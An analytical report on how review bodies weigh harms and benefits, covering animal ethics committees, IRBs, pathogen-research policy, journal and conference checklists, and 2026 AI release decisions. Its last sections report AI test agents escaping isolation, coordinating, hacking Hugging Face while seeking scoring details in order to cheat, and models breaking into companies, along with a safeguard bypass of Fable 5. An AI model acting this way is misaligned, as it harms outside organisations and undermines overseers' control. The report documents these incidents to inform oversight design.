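A developer might also argue that the benefits of a general-purpose model are too diffuse to forecast, because millions of people will use it for purposes nobody has thought of yet. This is a good objection to demanding one precise total, but a weaker one to asking for a rough range, because a company that has released several models has records of how customers used them. Some decisions don't require a total at all. To compare a general release with a restricted one, reviewers need to know only what the excluded users would lose and how much danger excluding them would prevent.

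Anthropic explained that its section on benefits was short because the risks were low, and wrote that the section might become "more load-bearing" if they rose. Matching the depth of review to the risk is reasonable, and ethics committees also spend less time on low-risk projects. This works less well when the risk rating is uncertain, as it was for new weapons, or when a simple precaution could reduce an already low risk. A company that waits until risks are high to learn how to estimate benefits will also have to produce its first serious estimate when it is under the most pressure to go ahead.

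*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports for increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also considers honesty about constraints better than commitments that the company won't keep. Anthropic has exposed itself to more criticism than developers that publish no such judgement. If a scoring system only penalises weak answers, other companies could learn not to answer at all.

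The published text may also understate how much the companies analyse. Anthropic promises to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and OpenAI's safety group makes recommendations that outsiders may never see. Either company could have a careful internal comparison of a general release with a delayed one, or could equally have nothing beyond a conversation among executives. An outside evaluator with access to the internal papers could find out by asking which options the decision-makers had in front of them when they approved a model.

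## What happens when committees deliberate

Members of animal ethics committees describe a more thorough review than researchers find when they read the committees' documents or transcripts of their meetings. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) found only 12 qualifying studies published between December 2012 and June 2024. Seven relied on members' accounts in surveys, interviews or discussion groups, and five used documents or transcripts.

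Members' accounts differ most clearly from the transcripts and forms on reduction and replacement. Most members said they made sure that researchers used an appropriate number of animals, but in the transcripts and forms, committees often overlooked reduction or treated it as a question of sample size, without asking, for example, whether laboratories could share tissue or data. In a US survey led by Silverman with 768 respondents, members also reported thorough searches for alternatives to animals, but the documents and transcripts contained only sporadic discussion of replacement.

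However, these comparisons involve different committees. The only transcripts came from ten American committees, and two of the 12 studies each used 87 transcripts. The other documents were 14 Canadian forms, the membership lists of 21 American committees, and the 18 applications and decisions from the Swedish pilot study. If the surveyed committees were more careful than the recorded ones, the surveys and recordings could both be accurate. Researchers would have to survey and record the same people to show that members are wrong about their own work.

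The evidence about benefits is more consistent. Committees discussed harms more often and in more detail than benefits, which were among the least discussed topics. Application forms rarely included questions about benefits. Some members were confident about how they weighed harms and benefits, while others thought decisions centred on technical improvements. Tjärnström and colleagues studied 74 Swedish committee members and found that researchers were more likely than other members to believe that their committee considered everything relevant, so a survey's result depends partly on who answers it.

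Some American committees may have neglected benefits without breaking the law, because US law, unlike EU law, doesn't specifically require them to weigh benefits against harms. Some experts at an international forum also described instructions to ignore a project's social value and focus on reducing harm.

### Recordings of review board meetings

American boards for human research must compare risks with benefits, but they often approve a study without discussing the comparison. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 meetings at ten leading academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009, in which boards reviewed 104 studies. The researchers read each application to see which relevant Common Rule criteria it did not adequately cover, then checked whether the board raised them. They did not mark a board down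 for ignoring a subject, such as privacy, that the application already dealt with well.

| Criterion | Applications that left a gap | Gaps the board discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting vulnerable participants | 55 | 48 (87%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 65 (79%) |
| Protecting privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 39 (75%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 27 (46%) |
| Comparing risk with benefit | 91 | 39 (43%) |
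| Selecting participants fairly | 52 | 21 (40%) |

*Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012) reports that only 13 applications adequately compared risk with benefit. Boards discussed the comparison for another 39 studies. For the other 52, half of the total, it was missing from both the application and the meeting. Boards were much better at asking how to reduce a risk than whether the remaining risk was worth taking. In an interview included in the paper, Lidz explained that boards generally failed to consider the benefit because members often took it for granted that the research was a good thing.

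By contrast, boards discussed informed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews and raised questions or asked for changes in 92. *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* (2013) quotes one board member who, after hearing the results, said that members spend all their time "fussing about the wording of the consent form". A clear form helps patients judge a risk for themselves, but the Common Rule requires the board to judge it too.

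These figures may make review boards in general look better than they are. The ten centres agreed to the recordings and were among the biggest recipients of federal research money, so they should have been able to do this well. The researchers also counted whether a board raised a topic, which is easier for a board than analysing it. In the project's coding guide, *Topic Codes for IRB Meetings*, one example of talk about risk is a chair's remark that the medications carried "some potential harms". Still, Lidz was impressed by how thoughtful the discussions were. The recordings are more than 17 years old, and boards may have changed since.

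### Why committees prefer technical details

Committees tend to have more members who can improve a procedure than who can judge a benefit. An animal committee typically includes a vet, who can suggest better pain relief or housing. In the American transcripts, vets and chairs made the most comments per person. Fewer members know enough statistics to tell whether an experiment will answer its question. Lidz pointed out that on boards for human research, a cardiologist reviewing a kidney study may not know enough to judge even its risks.

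The boards' own guidance gives them limited help. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched the manuals, checklists and templates of 35 American non-profit institutions for topics that affect a trial's scientific merit. Nearly all mentioned study design, but only about half mentioned reducing bias. About a tenth mentioned controlling for confounders, which are outside factors that can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. In earlier interviews that the paper cites, some board members admitted to ignoring scientific merit, and others felt unqualified to assess it.

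Boards do discuss some of the science, though. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* notes that the boards Lidz recorded often asked researchers to change their study designs. A member can ask for an extra blood test or a longer follow-up without deciding whether the result would be worth the risk.

Members may also assume that somebody else has already established the benefit. Waltz led interviews with 45 current and former members of American animal committees and review boards. A funder's earlier approval often influenced how they assessed a project's scientific merit and social value, and trust in the applicant's expertise led to less scrutiny. If a committee treats the grant as proof of benefit, nobody may compare that benefit with the harm. In one of Silverman's surveys, however, members said that an applicant's credentials did not affect the quality of review.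 Both findings come from members' own accounts, so they don't establish whether credentials affect review.

Time is limited too. The recorded boards reviewed about five studies per meeting and discussed consent for almost all of them. A long consent form nearly always contains a sentence that someone can improve, so editing it can easily use up the time available for harder questions.

Members can also agree more easily on technical questions. If a vet proposes a stronger painkiller, the applicant can accept it and everyone can see the improvement. If a member says that the expected knowledge isn't worth the animals' suffering, the dispute is about values and is much harder to settle. The applicant may also be a colleague. Milford and colleagues report that members find weighing harms against benefits difficult and frustrating, and note that EU law has a detailed scheme for assessing harms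 but none for benefits.

Laypeople may be more willing to question a project's value, but they often have less influence. Some lay members in Sweden felt excluded because they lacked knowledge or seemed emotional. Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded 17 meetings of American review boards and found that community members were rarely primary reviewers, the members who examine a study most closely on behalf of the board.

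Interviews can't establish which of these reasons matters most, since members may find it easier to blame a lack of time than to admit deferring to a famous applicant. The reasons also call for different remedies. A committee that lacks the expertise to judge benefits won't be helped by more time, and adding an expert makes no difference if everyone treats the grant as settling the matter. Lidz suggested that chairs use a checklist, but he had also seen boards use checklists on vulnerable groups without discussing why a study excluded those groups.

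### Does silence mean agreement?

Members might say nothing because they agree. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* argues that in many cases a lack of discussion may mean the proposal is straightforward or conventional. If a study takes one extra tube of blood from healthy adults to improve a common test, all ten members of a committee could see that it is acceptable, and a debate would waste their time.

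This is a good reason not to infer too much from written records. Minutes of US board meetings must show who attended, what the board did and how members voted. A unanimous vote could have followed half an hour of discussion about risks and benefits, or none. The stock sentences in the Swedish decisions are just as hard to interpret.

The recordings are stronger evidence because in 52 cases, nobody made the comparison aloud and the application hadn't made it adequately either. Each member would have had to work out the benefit alone and conclude that it justified the risk. That is plausible for the blood test, but the recorded studies probably weren't all so simple, because US boards can approve many minimal-risk studies without a full meeting.

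Committees also disagree with one another, which makes unspoken agreement within a committee less likely. Milford and colleagues cite earlier research that found poor agreement between animal research committees about harms, benefits and final decisions. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist who studies research ethics, says even boards at the same institution review the same study differently. Researchers could test for unspoken agreement by asking each member, right after a vote, to write down the study's main benefit and how likely it is. If the answers differed widely, the members would have agreed only on the decision.

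### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | How members of many committees see their work | Whether they do what they report |
| Interview | Members' reasons, including pressures that nobody writes down | How common those reasons are, and motives that members don't admit |
| Applications, minutes and decisions | What the applicant supplied and which reasons the committee recorded | Spoken discussion and unwritten inferences |
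| Recording of a meeting | What members raise and who speaks | Private reasoning, and work by staff or reviewers before the meeting |
| Audit | Which projects reach the reviewers and how officials apply the rules | Confidential deliberations |

Surveys and recordings give very different impressions of whether boards weigh risk against benefit. In *Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia*, 23 of 26 boards reported evaluating whether risks are reasonable in relation to expected benefits, while only nine reported evaluating how researchers protect confidential data. In the American recordings, where applications left gaps, boards took up privacy far more often than the comparison of risk with benefit.

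The two studies cover different countries and questions, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure how much members exaggerate. Members may also be sincere. A board that approves a study has, in effect, accepted its risks as reasonable, and a member could report this as an evaluation even if nobody compared the risks with the benefits.

More recordings of committee deliberations would help, but researchers have mostly studied other aspects of review. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, which covers ethics review of human research, found that 53% of the publications it analysed assessed the structures and procedures of review boards. Only 13% compared the boards' performance with existing standards or laws.

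### Projects that reviewers never see

Even a well-run committee can't review a project that nobody sends it. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, found this weakness in the federal review of high-risk pathogen research. The Department of Health and Human Services introduced the review process in 2017 for research involving pathogens that scientists had made more transmissible or harmful and that could cause a pandemic.

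The review's written requirements were demanding. A panel had to consider whether the potential benefits to society justified the risks, whether a safer method would work as well, and whether the work was ethical.

But the panel could review only the proposals that funding agencies referred to it. Agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen, and the policy didn't define the phrase. One expert told GAO that it could mean either more likely than not or certain. Officials who put the chance at 30% would not refer the project under either reading, though a 30% chance of creating a pandemic pathogen is a strong reason for review.

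By September 2022 the panel had reviewed three proposals, all from one institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). That may have been the right number, since the department's other agencies rarely or never fund such work, but GAO objected that the department couldn't be sure it was. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined, but the institute that made all three referrals had written its own guidance, which advised staff to err on the side of inclusion.

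The panel's work was also hard to check. The department withheld members' names, partly because staff had received threats, and didn't explain publicly how the panel applied its criteria. The panel found one proposal acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after a revision that avoided enhanced pathogens. Outsiders can't tell how the panel had assessed that safer approach. GAO listed two of its recommendations, to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about the reviews, as still open in March 2025.

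Referring more projects would not have settled the dispute about benefits. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found no broad agreement about them. According to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, sources broadly agreed that the research carries inherent risks but disagreed about whether it had contributed directly to vaccines or treatments.

A policy written in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The administration released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*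 (2026).

The new policy bans federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous. Agencies can fund "potential" cases only after an independent panel reviews them and makes a recommendation. Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into either category. If it might, they must work with a committee at their institution on an initial risk-benefit analysis. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they must then complete a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The panel should respond within 90 days where practicable, and it must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations.

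The new wording partly clarifies the scope. A project has "potential" if relevant experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a dangerous outcome, which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. A 30% chance would almost certainly qualify, but a 2% chance might not.

Researchers still decide first whether their work falls under the policy, and they have a strong reason to say it doesn't, because covered work could be ruled out for federal funding. Funding agencies must look for cases that researchers missed, and the panel may audit up to 25% of negative statements each year. The policy sets no minimum number of audits, but a deliberately false statement can make an offender ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. An AI law would need similar checks if developers decided whether a new model was different enough from the last one to require review.

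Some of the weighing may also happen before the panel sees a project. Under a footnote to the definition of dangerous research, officials and researchers should weigh potential contributions to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against the harm to society. On one reading, a researcher could decide that the benefits put a project outside the definition, and the panel would never see the comparison. Agency heads can request a faster review in an emergency or for national security, but only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, so they would have to judge the balance before the panel had examined it.

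Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous projects stays in force until agencies issue their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

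## Whether changing a form changes what is examined

When applications lack an analysis, an agency can add a question about it to the form, as Sweden did for animal experiments in 2023. Few people have tested whether this works. The closest evidence comes from scientific journals and AI conferences, which have added questions to their own forms. Authors usually answered these questions after finishing the research, so the results are better evidence of how people describe their work than of how they would plan it.

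### A randomised trial at PLOS ONE

In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested a checklist based on ARRIVE, a set of guidelines for reporting animal experiments. Between March and June 2015, the journal PLOS ONE randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. For 845 manuscripts, it emailed the authors to say that they must complete the checklist and give the page on which the manuscript covered each item. It handled the other 844 as usual. Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers didn't know that a trial was under way.

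The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the other. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper came from, scored them on 38 items. No paper complied with every item. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other.

Only one item clearly improved. In the checklist group, 74.1% of papers adequately described the animals' food, lighting and other living conditions, compared with 52.1% in the other group. These details are easy to add to a finished manuscript. About 3% of papers in each group reported what the work implied for the 3Rs, the item closest to an ethics committee's concerns.

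Full compliance was a very demanding target. The trial was also designed to detect only large changes in single items, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, so it could have missed smaller gains. For example, 7.5% of papers in the checklist group explained how the researchers had chosen the number of animals, compared with 3.5% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

The journal reminded authors who hadn't sent a checklist but let their manuscripts go ahead without one, including 31 of the 332 accepted papers. Leaving those papers out of the analysis made little difference to the results. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts either, so an author could claim that page 6 described the blinding without anyone checking. The trial therefore tested the effect of asking questions without following up on the answers, and an agency that adds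 questions without adding staff to check the answers could expect a similar result.

### The checklist at the Nature journals

A similar checklist seems to have worked better at the Nature journals. From May 2013, the journals required authors to complete a 10-item checklist when revising life-science papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares papers submitted before and after the change with papers on similar topics in other journals. The main measure was whether a paper addressed randomisation, blinding, the calculation of sample size, and the exclusion of animals from the results.

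None of the 203 Nature papers on live animals covered all four before the change, and 31 of 189 (16.4%) did afterwards. In the other journals, one of 164 papers did so before the change and one of 189 did afterwards.

Four subjects are easier to cover than 38 items, but this doesn't explain why the two checklists had such different results, because Hair and colleagues also scored the PLOS ONE papers on the same four subjects, using slightly different definitions.

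| Share of papers that addressed the subject | PLOS ONE, no request | PLOS ONE, checklist requested | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 29% | 42% | 10% | 68% |
| Blinding | 19% | 19% | 6% | 63% |
| Sample-size calculation | 4% | 8% | 4% | 64% |
| Excluded animals | 13% | 14% | 14% | 31% |
| All four | 1% | 1% | 0% | 16% |

Enforcement is probably part of the explanation. The Nature journals made their checklist compulsory, and their editors worked with authors to get it completed. They also introduced it at the revision stage, when authors are closer to publication and have more reason to cooperate. The checklist had 10 items instead of 38, which made it easier to complete and check. Because the Nature journals differed from PLOS ONE in all of these ways, the comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

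The studies also had different designs. PLOS ONE assigned the checklist at random, so the two groups should have been otherwise alike. At the Nature journals, editors and reviewers may have begun paying more attention to reporting when the checklist appeared. Reporting of most of the four subjects was also improving gradually in both sets of journals. The comparison journals were mostly less prestigious, so the study doesn't show that the Nature journals improved more than their closest rivals.

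Two other studies give similar evidence. Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017), in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, compared Nature, which required a checklist, with Cell, which only recommended that authors report similar details. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* used software to score papers. Nature's average score rose by nearly two points over a few years, while the score of PNAS, which had published several calls for more rigour, rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. These studies suggest that urging authors to be more rigorous isn't enough. But they concern the same change at Nature, so they can't separate the effect of the form from that of the editors' efforts either.

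Authors at the Nature journals usually complied by stating that they hadn't taken a precaution. After the change, 63% of papers on live animals addressed blinding, but only 22.8% reported using it, up from 4%. A "no" is still useful to a review body. If a developer writes that it did not consider a restricted release, reviewers can ask why, whereas they might not notice a missing answer. However, they still can't see how a restricted release compares with the proposed one.

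### NeurIPS and the broader impact statement

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the possible consequences of their work for society, "both positive and negative". This requirement was closer to harm-benefit analysis than the journals' checklists were, though authors didn't have to say whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with just "Not applicable". A quarter of theory papers did so, compared with 2% of application papers. The conference had told researchers doing very theoretical work that they could opt out, which means many of these answers followed the instructions. The average statement was 169 words long.

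Authors wrote more readily about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" per statement and 3.6 for "negative". This measure is crude because an author may mention a use in healthcare as a benefit without using any of those words. But when Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements, they also found that some authors left out negative effects or denied there were any.

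The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these subjects. A developer can evidently produce a substantial analysis if it assigns people to the job. But in a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statement.

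Authors had little reason to do more, because the conference set no standard of quality. The official guidance was also limited, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), which reports that authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed.

The statement's name may also have misled some authors. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that research funders also require applicants to describe their impact, but tend to word their criteria in terms of public benefit and society's needs. Researchers used to writing grant applications could easily have taken "broader impact" as another invitation to promote their work. A plain question about who might be harmed would be harder to misread, though nobody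 seems to have compared the two wordings in a test.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed "any potential negative societal impacts". The organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. The conference raised the limit by one page, but authors could use that page for something else.

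By 2024 the checklist question covered both positive and negative impacts again. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "No" and explains that it briefly discusses a benefit but no negative impacts. This may be reasonable for a statistical method. A reviewer can at least see from the answer what is missing, but someone still has to decide whether the omission matters.

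### The objection that longer forms breed stock answers

Applicants who face dozens of questions may write just enough to reach the next one. Some evidence supports this worry. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 checklist answers from papers at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. Although the organisers published the answers to the 23-question checklist, 53% of authors in the main part of the conference dismissed the question about potential risks. When authors answered "No" to a question that required an explanation, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing.

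Word counts are a rough guide to effort, since a short answer such as "our data contain no personal information" could be complete. Authors also gave poor answers that looked acceptable. Some answered "Yes" to the question about risks and referred readers to a section that discussed only technical limitations. One checklist contained more than 40 references to fewer than five sections of the paper, so a reviewer would have to reread the same few pages many times to check them all.

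In animal research, *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found that only three of 250 publications from 2018 had a completed checklist. The checklist answers didn't always match the papers, and authors marked some animal welfare items "not relevant". Three checklists are too few to generalise from, but the Swedish form's automatic text on housing caused a similar problem.

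Form length can't be the whole explanation. NeurIPS gave authors a single open question in 2020, and many still wrote very little. At EMNLP, the question about risks had the highest share of blank explanations, 17.1%, although it was the second item on the form and authors who answered in order were unlikely to be tired by then. They may have skipped it because it was harder than the technical questions and leaving it blank had no consequences. None of these studies randomly assigned authors to a long or a short form, so the objection about length remains plausible but untested.

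Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count. This would eliminate blank answers but also reward padding, which AI now makes almost effortless. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024), volunteers sent 234 submissions to a GPT-4-based assistant that criticised their answers to the NeurIPS checklist. Authors submitted 40 papers twice and rewrote at least one explanation in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten explanations at least doubled in length.

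Three of these authors also changed their answer on societal impacts from "not applicable" to "yes", so the feedback may have led a few to reconsider the question. There was no control group, and longer answers don't prove that anyone had thought harder. In a separate test, Goldberg and colleagues used AI to rewrite explanations, and the assistant became much more lenient even when the new explanations were fabricated. For the question about research ethics, its scores varied about as much between repeated readings of one paper as between different papers. An agency that relied on such a tool might therefore accept a well-written but false explanation, or reach a different verdict if it ran the same application twice. Newer models may be better reviewers, but applicants can also use them to write more convincing explanations.

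An agency could make padding harder by asking a specific question, such as how much of a model's expected benefit would remain if only vetted laboratories could use it. An evasive answer to that question would be easier to recognise than a vague paragraph about "societal impact". This is an inference, since none of these studies tested such a question.

### When a reviewer objects

At ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, a reviewer can flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked at what authors did after a flag. They found 2,498 submissions from 2021 to 2026 with a recorded flag, 1,857 of which were rejected or withdrawn. They matched 446 of those with later versions and compared each later version with the original concern.

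| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly in wording, such as a new discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| In methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last group included removing people's identifying details, adding safety evaluations and obtaining approval from an institutional review board. Some of these authors might have made the same changes without a flag, since research plans change for other reasons, and there was no comparison with unflagged papers to rule this out. Authors who abandoned a project because of a flag don't appear in the figures, so flags may have had more effect than the figures suggest. Some of the concerns may have been mistaken, in which case leaving the research unchanged was right.

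Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Authors could send the paper to another conference, where new reviewers might never learn about the concern. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview agreed. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers", which suggests this author did not expect it to change the research.

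If developers can choose among private auditors, they might hire a different one after a bad report. A company that needs a government licence can't escape an objection as easily, unless it moves abroad. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any earlier flags. A similar duty for developers would let the new auditor see what the previous one objected to.

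They also recommend an ethics review before the full paper, when authors can still change their data or experiments. By the time a conference reviews a finished paper, authors can improve its discussion of harms in an afternoon, but improving an experiment could take months.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University tried reviewing projects at that earlier stage through the Ethics and Society Review, which a group of its researchers developed in 2020. Researchers seeking grants for AI projects had to go through the review before they could receive the money. *ESR* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a panel from different disciplines across the university that gave researchers early feedback on their projects' risks to society.

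This is the closest of these examples to pre-approval review. The panel considered harms to society, including some that institutional review boards should not consider under the Common Rule. Researchers could also respond by changing the project, not just the paper about it. For instance, if a team planned to build a system that infers people's emotions from video, a panel could suggest, before anything was built, that the team restrict access to it.

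The review process combined several features, including questions about harm, a panel to discuss the answers, and the prospect of not receiving the grant. Even if projects improved, it would be hard to say which feature was responsible. Measuring the effect of the whole process would require comparing these projects with similar ones that were funded without review. A university grant is also worth much less than permission to release a frontier model, so a company would have more reason than a grant applicant both to do what a panel wanted and to hide problems from it.

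In 2021 Bernstein and colleagues reported interest in extending the process to other fields, such as bioengineering and data science. Conferences have mostly used milder measures. According to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), the organisers of FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, encouraged authors in 2024 to include an "adverse impact statement". Authors who study the ethics of technology may well include one, but a company with a valuable model to release has much less reason to.

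### Which features seem to matter

| Feature of the review | Best evidence | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit question, with no check on the answer | PLOS ONE trial: one item in 38 clearly improved | Tested for reporting, with little effect |
| A shorter form | The Nature journals had 10 items and better results than PLOS ONE | Inferred |
| Someone responsible for checking the answers | Editors' involvement at the Nature journals; an earlier trial of peer review | Tested for reporting; inferred for harm-benefit analysis |
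| A consequence for a blank or poor answer | Concessions at ICLR while scores could change; Stanford's control of grants | Inferred |
| Review before the work begins | Stanford's process; few changes to finished research at ICLR | Inferred |

The earlier trial in the third row took place at a biomedical journal. Hair and colleagues cite it as evidence that reporting improves when someone checks manuscripts against guidelines during peer review. This trial is the best support for making a named reviewer responsible for an answer. But checking whether a paper mentions its sample size is much easier than judging a forecast of a model's benefits, and a reviewer assigned to the forecast would need the time and expertise to question it.

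An explicit question probably still matters, even though it did little by itself at PLOS ONE. Without one, an agency can't return an application because the answer was left blank, and an applicant can fairly say that nobody asked. But the Swiss applications showed that a question achieves little when officials don't insist on an answer.

The evidence on consequences is harder to apply. If an applicant faces a penalty only until the decision, it has a reason to promise whatever the reviewers want to hear and then break the promise, as some authors did at ICLR. The agency could make an AI developer's promises conditions of approval and check later whether the developer had kept them. Those checks would need penalties too, since drug companies have left many promised studies unfinished.

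## What the 2026 training and release decisions show

In 2026 the US government suspended two released AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed, restricted or shelved several of their own. When they announced these decisions, they discussed danger at length and benefits only in general terms. Several of the incidents behind the decisions happened while developers were still training or testing models.

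### The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

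According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get round Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a method that worked across a wide range of dangerous tasks. Officials therefore had test results before the launch, but because it didn't need the government's approval, they never had to use those results to decide whether to allow it.

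The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension removed very little danger, because attackers could get the same help from other models.

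Anthropic had a large stake in that finding, and the government's side is hard to assess. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence when it shut the models down. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not made the order public.

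The suspension also harmed people who relied on the models. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and organisations that used Mythos 5 to protect their software lost access too. On 26 June officials let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June they lifted the controls on both models. They may have restored defensive uses first because those seemed the most valuable. They could have considered such an exception on 12 June, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

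When the export controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). An emergency restriction had become something close to an approval process. Under the terms reported in *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and future model releases.

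Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The company acknowledged this drawback but did not estimate how much legitimate work the filter would disrupt.

The White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI's Sam Altman didn't mind extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Officials who choose the customers also decide who gets the benefits, so they need a stated basis for preferring one user to another.

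Anthropic is drafting a common scale for rating such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's version scores how far a method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to obtain. An official with those scores could judge the danger better than anyone outside government could in June, but the scores would not cover what users lose in a suspension.

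### The July breach and OpenAI's first pause

The next decisions followed the breach of Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability, using several models, including an unreleased one that the company called highly persistent. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the test was scored. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

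OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened, Fortune (2026) reports.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, so many that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted. Their scope excluded earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remedies. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of why they were disposed to do it. METR thinks a full investigation should trace such behaviour to its causes in training and check the remedies, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

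OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the breach and early evidence about the company's next model, Astra, as reasons for slowing down. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

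Before the breach, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on large reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools. The breach suggests that staff underestimated the danger of tests.

The expanded monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. These cases include few other figures for the resources a precaution requires.

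KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar failures at other developers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, that its models had broken into three organisations. In August Meta disclosed a breach of another company and blamed a misconfiguration in a test by an outside security firm. In September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May.

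The Meta case is a warning for anyone designing an approval system, because reviewers would probably ask for more testing by outside firms, and each firm would need a secure place to do it.

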